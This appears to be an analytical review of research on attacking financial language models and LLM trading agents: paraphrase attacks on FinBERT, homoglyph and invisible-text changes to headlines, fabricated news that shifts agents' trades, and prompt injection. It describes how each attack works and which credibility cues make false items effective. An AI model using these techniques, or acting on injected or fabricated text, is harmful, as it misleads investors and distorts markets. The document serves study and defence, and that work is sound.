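All of the attack studies used software to judge whether the rewording preserved the meaning. Xie and colleagues chose replacement words with similar embeddings, but words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. Leippold and Turetken used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases and to check them. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the text sounded, so their conclusion that human evaluators would not notice the changes goes beyond the scores they report.

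Even a small error rate in GPT-4o's judgments matters, because the attacks search for disagreement between models. If GPT-4o misjudges one paraphrase in 25 and the target model labels it correctly, the ranking is likely to pick that paraphrase, and the attack then counts GPT-4o's mistake as the target's. A better test would ask several people who know finance to label the altered sentences without seeing the originals, and count only the cases where the correct label had stayed the same.

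The studies also differ on which original predictions they include. Xie and colleagues attacked only correct predictions, as did Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari. Can Türetken, who introduced the paraphrase method in the master's thesis *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), notes that the method does not need correct labels. A rewording can therefore change a label that was already wrong, and can even correct it. This makes little difference on the PhraseBank, where FinBERT was right 97.2% of the time, but it could matter more on datasets where the model is less accurate.

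For these reasons, success rates are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks. Liu and colleagues report a rate of about 90%, as do Cioboata and Bildea, but the first study counts an attack as successful when the label changes and the second when it does not. Liu and colleagues also use two definitions within one paper. For sentiment models they report the share of attempts that succeed. For trading agents they report the drop in accuracy, so an agent whose accuracy fell from 89.4% to 36.2% counts as a 53.2% success. As a share of the agent's originally correct answers, the drop would be about 60%.

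A low success rate is especially hard to interpret. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a single successful paraphrase proves a weakness, while a failed search shows only that the paraphrases tried did not work. For example, FinBERT's predecessors in the 2023 study looked robust until someone tried a better method.

### From a changed label to a changed order

Most of these experiments measure only the model's label. Whether an order changes depends on what the trading system does with it. Suppose the system uses the seven-day average from the Nvidia example, ten headlines about a company appear in a day, and an attack moves one of them from +0.9 to −0.9. The day's average falls by 0.18 and the seven-day average by about 0.026. A week of fairly good news might score 0.4, so the position would change only if the combined signal was already close to a threshold. A program that trades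 on each headline as it arrives lacks this protection because it doesn't average the scores.

The type of error matters too, because a strategy that can go long or short may only miss a trade if the model scores good news as neutral, but may bet in the wrong direction if the model scores it as negative. Johnsen reports that FinGPT's most common error was turning positive labels neutral. It did this to 35% of its positive labels on the tweets and 36% on SEntFiN, and turned fewer than 11% negative. FinBERT made more full reversals than FinGPT.

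Klement, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, argues that ordinary differences in journalists' wording are a more practical concern than deliberate attacks, and that an attacker would need to break into a fund's data feed. But companies write their own press releases and filings, so they could manipulate the text without breaking into the feed.

The rerun by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari gives some support to Klement's second point. For 11% of sentences, at least one of four randomly chosen paraphrases changed the label, so a single random paraphrase would change it for somewhere between about 3% and 11%. Even without an attacker, FinBERT might mislabel several in every hundred sentences that it would have labeled correctly in another wording. This is only a rough guide, because GPT-4o's paraphrases may differ from the normal variation in journalists' wording. Accidental errors should also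 partly cancel out when a system averages many articles, whereas an attacker can push all the errors in one direction.

### Testing and retraining a model

A firm can look for fragile sentences before an attacker does. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose an index that combines how close a sentence is to a change of label with how easily rewording moves it:

*Z* = *γ* ÷ √*Σ*

Here *γ* is the distance between the model's representation of the sentence and the boundary where the label changes. *Σ* measures how far the representation can move toward that boundary for a given change in meaning, as measured by the reference model. In theory, the label can change once the allowed change in meaning, *η*, exceeds *Z*. If *γ* is 2 and √*Σ* is 10, *Z* is 0.2, so an attacker with an allowance of 0.3 should succeed.

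The formula assumes that small changes in wording have proportional effects, which was not true of real paraphrases. It implied that about 97% of sentences were vulnerable at the largest allowance, but the search succeeded on only 39%. Part of this gap arose because the paraphrases rarely moved in the most damaging direction. *Z* was still useful for ranking sentences by fragility. Given one sentence that an attack could flip and one that it could not, it correctly identified the more fragile one 91% of the time. A firm could use *Z* to decide which sentences to test more thoroughly or send to a person.

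The most direct remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Liu and colleagues tested a version of FinBERT trained this way. TextFooler's success rate on the PhraseBank fell from 7.0% to 2.0%, and that of GCG, another method that adds text, fell from 75.4% to 40.0%. ChameleonAttack still succeeded 75.0% of the time, down from 92.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that retraining may offer little protection against attacks not included in the training data.

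Training a model to keep its label when the wording changes could also make it even less responsive when the meaning changes. Cioboata and Bildea propose training on pairs of sentences with opposite meanings, which would push the model to respond more to meaning. A sensible test would include changes in wording and changes in meaning, and also check accuracy on ordinary news.

Johnsen reports that Leippold and Turetken also suggest combining models with different designs and converting sentences to a standard form before scoring them. Johnsen doubts that financial language has such a form. Credit scoring needs a remedy too. Schwab and Kriebel (2026) found in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* that small, neutral changes to borrowers' loan descriptions could substantially alter credit scores.

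### Are newer models harder to fool?

Firms can now afford to run much more capable models than FinBERT and FinGPT on large volumes of news. Johnsen argues that these models understand financial statements, whereas FinBERT only matches patterns. That is plausible, since a current general-purpose model should have little trouble recognizing that a smaller loss is good news. But there is little direct evidence on how well such models resist deliberate rewording.

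*Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP* (2025) includes a case study in which GPT-4 preserved causal and logical consistency better than other models as financial language shifted naturally, such as during a crisis. This does not show what would happen under attack. The paraphrase study doesn't show it either, because it used GPT-4o to decide which sentences kept their meaning and so was very unlikely to find GPT-4o disagreeing with those decisions.

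General-purpose models can also be vulnerable. Liu and colleagues attacked agents running on models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in versions with about 8 billion parameters, and the agents' accuracy fell by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. These models are small by current standards, and the attack needed access to their internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give customers. FinBERT's failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

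### Filings written for machines

Companies already choose their words with software in mind. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the SEC. They used the number of automated downloads to estimate how much of a company's readership was software (NBER, *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016.

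Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process and used fewer words that algorithms score as negative. To test whether machine readers were the reason, Cao and colleagues examined what changed after the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context in 2011. Many programs adopted the list. After its publication, measured negative sentiment fell more at companies with many machine readers than at others. The timing makes it less likely that those companies simply had better news to report, though machine downloads are only an indirect measure of who reads a filing.

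Executives also adapt how they speak. Researchers used software to analyze executives' voices on earnings calls and found that those at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive and excited, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*.

Much of this is ordinary presentation. A clearly formatted table helps people as well as programs, and replacing a gloomy word with a neutral one deceives no one if the facts and figures stay the same. Presentation becomes deceptive when a company states something false, leaves out something investors need to know, or buries bad news so that they are likely to miss it.

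A harder case is a filing that is accurate for a careful human reader but worded so that software will score bad news as good. The text could be identical to a paraphrase from the experiments and differ only in why someone wrote it. Companies have been avoiding listed words for years, and anyone with a copy of FinBERT could now test drafts of a press release and publish the one with the best score. Jiang, Cao and colleagues warn that writing for machines can lead to manipulation and collusion, though it can also improve communication.

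Cao and colleagues found that companies adjusted their tone more when they had more to gain, such as when they needed to raise money, and less when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits. This suggests that managers know the practice can be overdone.

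## How much can a hidden change to one headline cost a trading system?

In backtests by Rizvani and colleagues, invisible changes to one day's headlines about one stock lowered a trading system's return by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. Without the changes, the system returned 19.22% over 14 months. The loss is large for such a small change, but much of it seems to depend on how this system's trades happened to unfold, so it isn't a reliable estimate of what other firms would lose.

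This is the system from the Nvidia example, which combines price forecasts with sentiment scores. The simulated attacker altered every headline about one of the system's ten large US stocks on a single day, which might mean one headline on a quiet day or nine or more on a busy one.

### Two changes that readers can't see

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues described attacks on language software that use text changes people can't perceive. Rizvani and colleagues tested two such changes separately.

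One hidden change used look-alike letters. The Latin "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike have different numbers in Unicode, the standard computers use to store text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a foreign letter can turn a familiar token into a rare or unknown one. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested the effect on a detector of AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters let 13% of texts escape detection, and replacing 20% let 41% escape.

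Many programs already normalize text by converting different encodings of the same character to a single form. *Stringalign* (2026) points out that this doesn't merge look-alike characters, because Unicode treats them as different characters.

Rizvani and colleagues replaced letters only in company names. The sentiment scores barely changed, but the system could no longer match a headline to its company, so it did not use the news.

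For the other change, the researchers added a short phrase of bad news to each headline in a form that browsers don't display, so only the model would read it. The phrase was false evidence rather than prompt injection, because it contained no instructions.

Some real websites already contain hidden text aimed at machines. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed hidden or visible instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. They searched for phrases typical of instructions, so they would have missed false news hidden in a page.

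A website can also send software a different page from the one it sends people, with nothing hidden in either. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 10,000 popular sites, once as an ordinary browser and once under ChatGPT's name. The second request got the same page from 74% of sites, a different page from 5% and a refusal from 21%. Text written only for AI readers was rare. Refusals could still affect a trading system because they make it miss news, as look-alike letters do.

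The experiment doesn't establish how often altered headlines would reach a real system. The researchers bought genuine headlines from Refinitiv and altered them afterwards, so they didn't test whether the changes would survive a vendor's processing. But they found that three of four popular scraping tools kept hidden text and that none of the four converted look-alike letters by default. Of the 27 professionals they surveyed, 24 thought manipulated news could realistically cause a wrong trade, but the question didn't mention invisible changes.

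### Nine headlines about Nvidia

The researchers illustrate both changes with nine headlines about Nvidia from August 1, 2024. FinBERT scored six as clearly good news, one as almost neutral and two as mildly bad, for an average of 0.50. With the hidden phrase added, all nine scores were negative and the average was −0.89.

The system doesn't trade on one day's average, so the effect on its signal was smaller:

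change in the day's average = −0.89 − 0.50 = −1.39

change in the seven-day average = −1.39 ÷ 7 ≈ −0.20

The system's next action depends on the weights and the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the price forecast has a weight of 0.95, sentiment has a weight of 0.05, and the system buys when the combined signal is above 0.02. The forecast is a 0.5% rise, and the seven-day sentiment would have been 0.40 without the attack.

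signal without the attack = 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.025

signal with the attack = 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.015

The system now holds cash instead of buying Nvidia. It would go short only if the signal fell below −0.02, so even headlines that the model rates as very negative may cause only a missed purchase. But the altered day stays in the average for a week, so a one-day attack can affect seven daily decisions.

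An attacker who controlled only one of the nine headlines would achieve much less. The largest change to any single score was about 1.82, which would move the seven-day average by 0.03, and the system in the example would still buy. A rogue editor could therefore do less on a busy day if the headlines came from several publishers.

Look-alike letters should also do less damage than hidden text. The system normally matched eight of the nine headlines to Nvidia, with an average score of 0.45, but matched none after the attack. If it treats a day without matched news as neutral, the seven-day average falls by about 0.06, a third as much as it does with hidden text.

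### Results across all stocks and days

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the backtest for every combination of stock, day with news about that stock, and type of change, about 8,000 runs in all. They compared the final return in each run with the 19.22% return from the unaltered headlines.

With look-alike letters, the system failed to match 5,957 of 6,012 headlines, or 99.1%. It would have missed about 10% without the attack, so the attack accounts for about 89 percentage points. The average return fell by 3.67 percentage points to roughly 15.6%, which cut the profit on the system's starting capital of $1 million by about $36,700, or about a fifth.

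Hidden text reversed the sign of 65.6% of scores. The other scores don't necessarily show resistance, because the hidden text can't turn a headline negative if the model already scored it as negative. The return fell in 77.3% of runs, and the average loss was 3.18 points.

For Nvidia alone, the average loss was 1.7 points with look-alike letters and 3.2 with hidden text, which fits the arithmetic above. But across all ten stocks, look-alike letters did slightly more damage than hidden text, even though they should usually move the signal less. Rizvani and colleagues also report that look-alike letters changed at least one order in every run. This is surprising because a small change in the signal should often leave it on the same side of the threshold. The system may have been unusually sensitive, or the count may include later orders that changed because the first one did.

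The worst result was a loss of 17.7 points, after an attack on Tesla headlines from February 28, 2024. Altering Nvidia headlines from the next day raised the return by 4.58 points, the best result for the trading firm.

### How much of the loss is chance?

In their abstract, Rizvani and colleagues describe the 17.7 points as a reduction in annual returns, but their tables give cumulative returns over 14 months. At annual rates, the worst case is a fall from 16.3% to 1.3%, or 15 points, and the average loss from look-alike letters is about 3.1 points.

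A bigger difficulty is that one changed trade alters later trades. A missed purchase leaves more cash for other stocks, and a bad purchase leaves less. The altered headlines drop out of the sentiment average after a week, but the system is left with different holdings, which can diverge further from the original ones for the rest of the test.

This probably explains most of the Tesla loss. A position worth a tenth of the system's capital would lose 17.7% of that capital only if Tesla's price moved 177% in the wrong direction. Both types of change produced the same worst case on the same day, which suggests the loss depended more on which trade they disrupted than on how. The attack also came in the first month of the test, leaving more than a year for the effects to accumulate.

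Even so, the results leaned heavily towards losses. With look-alike letters, the average change in return was 4.46 points when gains and losses both count as positive, and −3.67 points when gains offset losses, which implies that total losses were about ten times total gains.

But all the runs replay the same 14 months and use the same 19.22% as their benchmark. If the original run was lucky, almost any disruption would tend to make the result worse. There is some reason to suspect it was lucky, because by the researchers' figures the system failed to match roughly 600 headlines even without an attack and still made a good profit. That would be hard to explain if every day of missing news about one stock cost several points.

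A control test would help separate the effect of the attack from that of disruption in general. The researchers could have dropped headlines at random, or made small random changes to the scores, and measured how often the return fell. The closest evidence is from *SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026), which tested an earlier system that traded 38 stocks on prices alone. A tiny change to one stock's price data on one day lowered the final return in just over 60% of cases. The attacker in that study could not calculate which changes would do the most harm. Hidden text lowered returns more often, in 77.3% of runs, but the two systems differ too much for a precise comparison.

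Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, did include a random control when they attacked models that forecast prices five minutes ahead. They altered the price data by about 0.02%, or a few cents on a $141 share, and made the models predict a rise more than 90% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on how often the models predicted a rise. Roughly half of the test cases were genuine rises, so many of those predictions needed no attack. The study measured only forecasts, not trading profits or losses. The price and headline studies show that small changes to data can mislead trading models, but neither gives a reliable estimate of what a typical firm would lose.

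### Noticing the loss

Even in the worst case, the system still returned about 1.5% over the 14 months. Its owners would see only that return, not the 19.22% they could have had. Rizvani and colleagues argue that owners would therefore be unlikely to suspect an attack and find it hard to tell one from bad luck in the market.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a strategy's annual return has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and one attack a year costs 3.1 points. To distinguish that loss from chance at the usual two-standard-error level, the firm would need about

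(2 × 15 ÷ 3.1)² ≈ 94 years

of results. The 15 points are an assumption, but even a much steadier strategy would need decades.

An alarm that flags low-confidence scores could also miss the attack. Hidden text left FinBERT's average confidence unchanged and raised that of OpenAI's o3 by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A firm could detect the attack more easily from the text than from its profits. On August 1, the number of headlines matched to Nvidia would have dropped from eight to zero, which would stand out in a log. If the firm had kept the original text, it could also use software to find the foreign letters or hidden words, which a person reading the news would not notice, and rerun the system without them to estimate the loss.

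### Which models were harder to fool?

Rizvani and colleagues replaced FinBERT with nine other models and repeated the tests. The last column of the table measures how much the return changed in either direction, not the average loss.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched despite look-alikes | Scores reversed by hidden text | Average change in return from look-alikes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
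| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 11.2% | 85.0% | 3.9 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 points |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 12.8% | 84.0% | 4.0 points |
| o3 | 16.8% | 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 points |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 46.4% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 36.0% | 45.0% | 2.6 points |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 35.7% | 80.7% | 2.6 points |
| 4o-mini | 15.9% | 14.1% | 46.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 points |
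| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 12.1% | 86.0% | 3.8 points |

The three finance-specific models made the most money and were among the easiest to mislead. Rizvani and colleagues see a tradeoff between profit and robustness. On these figures, o3 would be the better choice only if the chance of an attack during the 14 months were above about three in four. The seven general-purpose models don't show this tradeoff, though. Among them, o3 was the most profitable and the most robust, while Gemini Pro 1.5 made the least money and was one of the easiest to fool. The profit gaps are also small and come from a single test period.

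The researchers say o3 succeeded because it could reason, which let it recognize the Cyrillic letters and restore the company names. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro and GPT-5 can also reason and matched only about half of the altered headlines. FinBERT's result is also puzzling, because the researchers describe giving every model a written prompt to match headlines to companies, and a sentiment model can't answer such a prompt. They don't explain how FinBERT did the matching.

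The effects on trading are less certain than the effects on the models. For all nine alternatives to FinBERT, the reported share of days on which look-alike letters affected the system is the same, to one decimal place, as the fall in matching accuracy. One figure counts days and the other counts headlines, so they should rarely be this close. The hidden-text results raise a similar doubt. Hidden text reversed about as many scores for o3 as for GPT-5 and moved o3's scores much further on average, but it reportedly affected o3's system on 9.1% of days and GPT-5's on 46.8%.

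All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem better at reading look-alike letters. In *The new DDoS*, paultendo tested four models and found that the leading ones understood every visually identical substitution. But the altered text broke into more tokens, which could raise its processing cost fivefold.

An attacker who can test a model may still find characters that it misreads. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognize many look-alike characters, but it includes an example that Gemini did not recognize. *TinyAttack* (2026) used Unicode characters that change the style of letters, and reduced the performance of GPT and Gemini models by 6% to 88.5%, depending on the model and task.

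Newer models also tend to ignore invisible instructions. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid commands in characters that don't appear on screen and tested five models, including GPT-5.2. Without tools or hints about the hidden message, the models followed the commands at most 1.1% of the time. This is only weak evidence about how models handle bad news hidden in a headline, because a model can ignore a hidden instruction and still treat a hidden false statement as true.

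A better model may not help if the scraper removes the clues that text was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed embedded instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page's structure was preserved. False news could benefit in the same way, because a scraper that keeps a hidden sentence about losses but discards the code that hid it gives the model what looks like ordinary text.

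## Do language-model trading agents act on invented news?

Language-model trading agents often act on invented news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena found that a single fabricated item changed an agent's planned trade in 62% of attempts. Their agent was simple and ran on a cheap model, but models from late 2026 also follow false reports in most tests. The rate varies a lot with the stock, the trade the agent already planned and the wording of the item. These attacks all work without look-alike letters or hidden text.

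### False evidence and false instructions

Suppose an owner tells an agent to follow the price trend and take the news into account. A prompt injection might tell the agent to ignore those rules and buy, but developers train models not to let such text override the owner's instructions. A false report that a company's chief executive has been arrested doesn't conflict with those instructions. If the report were true, the owner would probably want the agent to sell, so an agent that sells is doing its job correctly based on false information.

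This makes the error hard to spot in the agent's behavior, because its stated reasons are sensible and its order breaks no rule. The error may also be hard to spot in the text, since a false report of an arrest can be word for word the same as a true one.

Wang and Saxena assume a weak attacker who has a public social media account, doesn't know which model or instructions the agent uses, and can't take over a news outlet.

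### One agent and 15 stocks

The agent in the experiment is about 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model. It receives a stock's price, some news, its own cash and holdings, and several technical indicators, figures that traders calculate from past prices and volumes to judge a trend. It decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. Wang and Saxena argue that individual investors are likely to use a low-cost model like this, because the advantage from fresh news fades within minutes and a stronger model costs more per decision.

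The researchers first recorded the trade the agent would make on ordinary news, then added one item and ran the agent again. An attempt counted as a success if the action or the number of shares changed at all. The main comparison used 25 fabricated items and 20 prompt injections, each tried ten times on 15 US stocks. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

Fabricated items succeeded 61.7% of the time and prompt injections 13.8%. Five of the injections tried to misuse tools, which this agent did not have. Without those five, injections succeeded 16.2% of the time, so fabricated items were still almost four times as effective. In 150 control runs with nothing added, the agent never changed its trade, so random variation does not explain the difference.

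The control runs don't show how often adding text, even a harmless headline, would change the trade. The tool attacks give a rough idea, because they could not work as intended but still changed the trade in 6.7% of runs.

The fabricated news and prompt injection groups also overlap, because five of the 25 fabricated items included an instruction to consider only the evidence they listed. These five don't explain the higher average for fabricated news, which rises to 64% without them. The result for prompt injection is less certain. Most of the injections were of a familiar kind, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, and a better one might have succeeded more often.

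Items that reported a concrete event succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 51% for vague claims that opinion had turned for or against a company. Two items changed the trade for every stock in every run. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

With only 15 stocks, a perfect score is consistent with a true rate as low as 78%. The ten repeats add little evidence because the researchers used a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer each time. For the same reason, the 10,000 decisions amount to far fewer independent tests.

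Counting any changed trade as a successful attack could also exaggerate an attacker's control. Wang and Saxena checked this with 22 other invented events, which changed the trade in 543 of 990 runs. In 87% of those 543 runs, the agent bought on false good news or sold on false bad news, as an attacker would want. In most of the others, the agent canceled a planned purchase after false bad news. Only nine changes were the opposite of what an attacker would want.

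### The trade the agent already planned

The success rate of fabricated news items ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, partly because the agent had different plans for each stock. The rate was 68% for the ten stocks it would otherwise have left alone and 48% for the five it planned to buy.

The gap was widest for a false set of technical indicators that pointed to a rise. It succeeded 91% of the time when the agent had planned to hold and 12% when it had planned to buy. When the agent had planned to buy, the false indicators pointed to the trade it was going to make anyway, so there was usually nothing to change. The 12% rate therefore doesn't mean the agent recognized them as false.

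A similar effect explains why good news worked better than bad. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71% of the time and a false report of weak earnings only 22%. The agent owned no shares in these tests, so it often could not respond to bad news by selling.

In a separate test where the agent owned shares, none of the attacks changed its trade. This doesn't show resistance either, because the agent already planned to sell, whether the position was making or losing money. That is strange for an agent that is supposed to follow trends, and it is a reason to doubt how well this agent represents the ones people use.

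Some of the planned trades also seem to have been close decisions. Prompt injections changed the trade in more than half of the runs for Amazon and for Nebius, a cloud-computing company, but never for Apple. If almost any extra text can change the decision on a stock, a high success rate for fabricated news about that stock is weaker evidence that the news itself mattered.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the owner had told the agent to trade aggressively. In a test on five stocks, they succeeded 70% of the time with that instruction and 28% of the time when the agent had been told to be conservative. The conservative agent never changed its decision on the three stocks it had planned to hold, but did so 70% of the time on the two it had planned to buy. The conservative instruction made the agent less willing to start a trade on false news, but didn't make it better at judging the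 news.

The agent's trades did depend on which company an item was about. False news about a different company changed its trade only 7% of the time, and most of those cases involved related companies, such as other technology firms and Nvidia.

Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 extra headlines to the feed for three stocks, and the false item still succeeded every time. But the extra headlines were general economic news repeated from a pool of 12, and none of them contradicted the false claim. A real company would quickly deny that its chief executive had been arrested, and other outlets would report the denial. The experiment shows that a large volume of unrelated news offers little protection, but it did not test what an agent would do after reading a denial.

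### Do a named source and urgent wording matter?

Wang and Saxena also tested which parts of the wording made the arrest report effective. The original version changed the trade every time, but versions without the named source, or without urgent wording such as "breaking" and "this morning", never did. Describing strong claims as unconfirmed cut their success by 60% to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence it can verify.

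The fall from 100% to 0% comes from only one claim about one stock, with five nearly identical repeats for each wording. Because the agent must choose between buying, selling and holding, a small difference in how likely it judges the news to be true can also produce an all-or-nothing result. For example, if it acts whenever its estimate is above 50%, a cue that raises the estimate from 45% to 55% would raise the success rate from 0% to 100%.

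The claim may also not have stayed the same. The source wording that the researchers removed mentioned federal investigators and a halt in trading. Those details make a report sound more credible, but they also make the news worse.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested forecasting systems, which search for news and estimate the probability of an event, on 500 questions with known answers. The systems used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Adding one fabricated article moved 56% of the targeted forecasts from one side of 50% probability to the other, and adding five moved about 70%.

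Without fabricated news, 12% of forecasts crossed the threshold when they were repeated, and 17% to 32% did when five balanced articles were added. With five fabricated articles, the share was 41 to 54 percentage points higher than with the balanced ones.

Lu and Zhang then changed the publisher's name on the same fabricated articles, but this made no practical difference. The average probability rose by 0.215 when the label named a major news agency, 0.212 for an obscure website and 0.214 for an outlet that appeared often in the archive.

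The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different things. Lu and Zhang changed only the label attached to an article of 350 to 500 words. They had asked for precise figures and quotes from named officials in every article, so the text contained signs of credibility regardless of the label. Wang and Saxena removed such signs from the text of a roughly 30-word item.

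The forecasting systems also condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting, and those points may have omitted the publisher's name. Wang and Saxena suggest another explanation, that trading agents give weight to sources in a way that forecasting systems do not. Testing that would require giving both kinds of system the same texts.

Other evidence suggests that a famous publisher's name adds little credibility. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), four language models judged whether to accept claims in news reports. Attributing the reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News did not make the models more likely to accept the claims. Two of them accepted identical copies less often when the copies carried those names.

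Material that only looks like evidence can be enough to make a language model act. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested whether models would commit themselves on events that nobody could predict. Seeing a panel of real data made them 13.2 percentage points more likely to do so, and seeing a panel of entirely invented data made them 12.3 points more likely. Three Claude models committed themselves 40.3% of the time with either panel and 1.4% of the time with none.

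### Are better models harder to mislead?

Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest items on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. The items succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-4o ignored false technical indicators, which conflicted with the real ones it had received. But it had no figures to check the claims about executives against, and it changed its trade 93% of the time after reading them.

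GPT-5 had different weaknesses. It did not act on the false report of an arrest for the two stocks where it had no position, but the false indicators succeeded 60% of the time overall. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 combinations of item and stock per model.

How the researchers presented a false item could matter as much as the choice of model. In most of their tests, they put the item at the end of the news under a heading that marked it as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. They therefore ran another test with 12 strong items on three stocks, placing each at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline.

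| Model | Success when marked as adversarial | Success as an ordinary headline |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A firm that ran only the marked test would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The heading was probably the main reason for its perfect score, but the item also moved from the end of the feed to the beginning, so the test can't separate the two effects. The 62% in the main experiment may also be too low, because that experiment used the heading too. A firm testing its own agent should put false items where they would appear in its real feed, without a warning.

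In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, each managing 300 shares in a company, by showing them an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When a model sold, it usually sold the whole position. Without the report, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded.

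This suggests that a false report does not need a named source to succeed. In the other study, a false report of an SEC investigation succeeded only 29% of the time, but the agent had no shares to sell.

The models differed more when the researchers replayed the false 2013 AP tweet and the 2023 report of an explosion near the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, almost always on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. It is unclear why it did not require confirmation of the SEC investigation as well. It may treat accounting trouble as more ordinary than an explosion, but the experiment did not test this.

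Gemini sold on the AP tweet 96% of the time when the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", but only 28% of the time when they kept the name, as in the original. Most of its other replies to the named version mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. The lower rate apparently came from memorization of the incident rather than an assessment of the claim. Famous hoaxes are therefore a poor test, because a model may do well on them and still trade on a new one.

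The most recent evidence comes from *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which measured the forecasts, not the trades, of five models, including GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. For each of 183 questions about stocks, Zhang and Stadie put one fabricated article at the top of a set of five. The article described an invented event but gave no price or forecast, so the model had to work out what the event meant for the stock.

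The article reversed between 75% and 97% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, depending on the model. Running the forecast again without the article reversed only 17%. The study also tested a harmless article for comparison, which Wang and Saxena did not. Adding a genuine news article changed 22% of decisions, and adding a fabricated one changed 64%.

The researchers designed each fabricated article to push a particular forecast in a particular direction, whereas the genuine articles were other news from the same period. The gap therefore doesn't show that false news influences models more than true news does. A true report of an equally important event might have had the same effect.

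The models had some ability to recognize the fabrications but rarely used it when forecasting. When Zhang and Stadie showed them each article separately and asked whether it was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the fakes, but also 46% of the genuine articles. When forecasting, they questioned the invented event in their written reasoning in at most about 6% of cases. Zhang and Stadie had instructed them to weigh the evidence, not to check it.

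A forecasting system must also find the false article before the article can affect its forecast. Systems that made a single forecast retrieved it only 2% to 15% of the time. Versions of two leading forecasting systems, which run many searches for each question, retrieved it about 90% of the time. Even then, they reversed only 33% and 41% of the forecasts that had contradicted the false article, partly because they also read many genuine articles. A trading agent that automatically receives every headline about a stock has no search step that might miss the false one.

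### What did the false trades cost?

Wang and Saxena also ran a two-month backtest on six stocks. The agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. It repeatedly received false good news in one version and false bad news in another. Each item of false good news led it to put $16,000 to $17,000 into the stock, or about 80% of what it could spend.

The attacker therefore controlled a large trade, but the victim didn't necessarily lose money. Accounts that received false good news ended with $1,309 more on average than they would have had without it. Most of that came from a gain of $4,904 on Micron, a maker of memory chips, and the average gain for the other five stocks was about $590. Accounts that received false bad news ended with $309 less on average, because the agent missed gains on some stocks that rose.

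Those gains came with more risk. With false good news, an account's largest fall from its peak value was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. The same purchases could have caused heavy losses in a falling market. The backtest also assumes that the false reports keep working for two months, although a company would have denied an invented arrest long before then.

The researchers did not measure any profit for the attacker, which would depend on how far the victim's orders moved the price. Wang and Saxena estimate that one agent's order would shift the cost of its trade by only $5 to $20 in a thinly traded stock, and by less in a large company's shares. Real accounts may also be smaller. The average Robinhood agent account holds roughly $1,700, so an agent that spent 80% of it would trade about $1,400. Any serious profit would therefore depend on misleading many agents at once.

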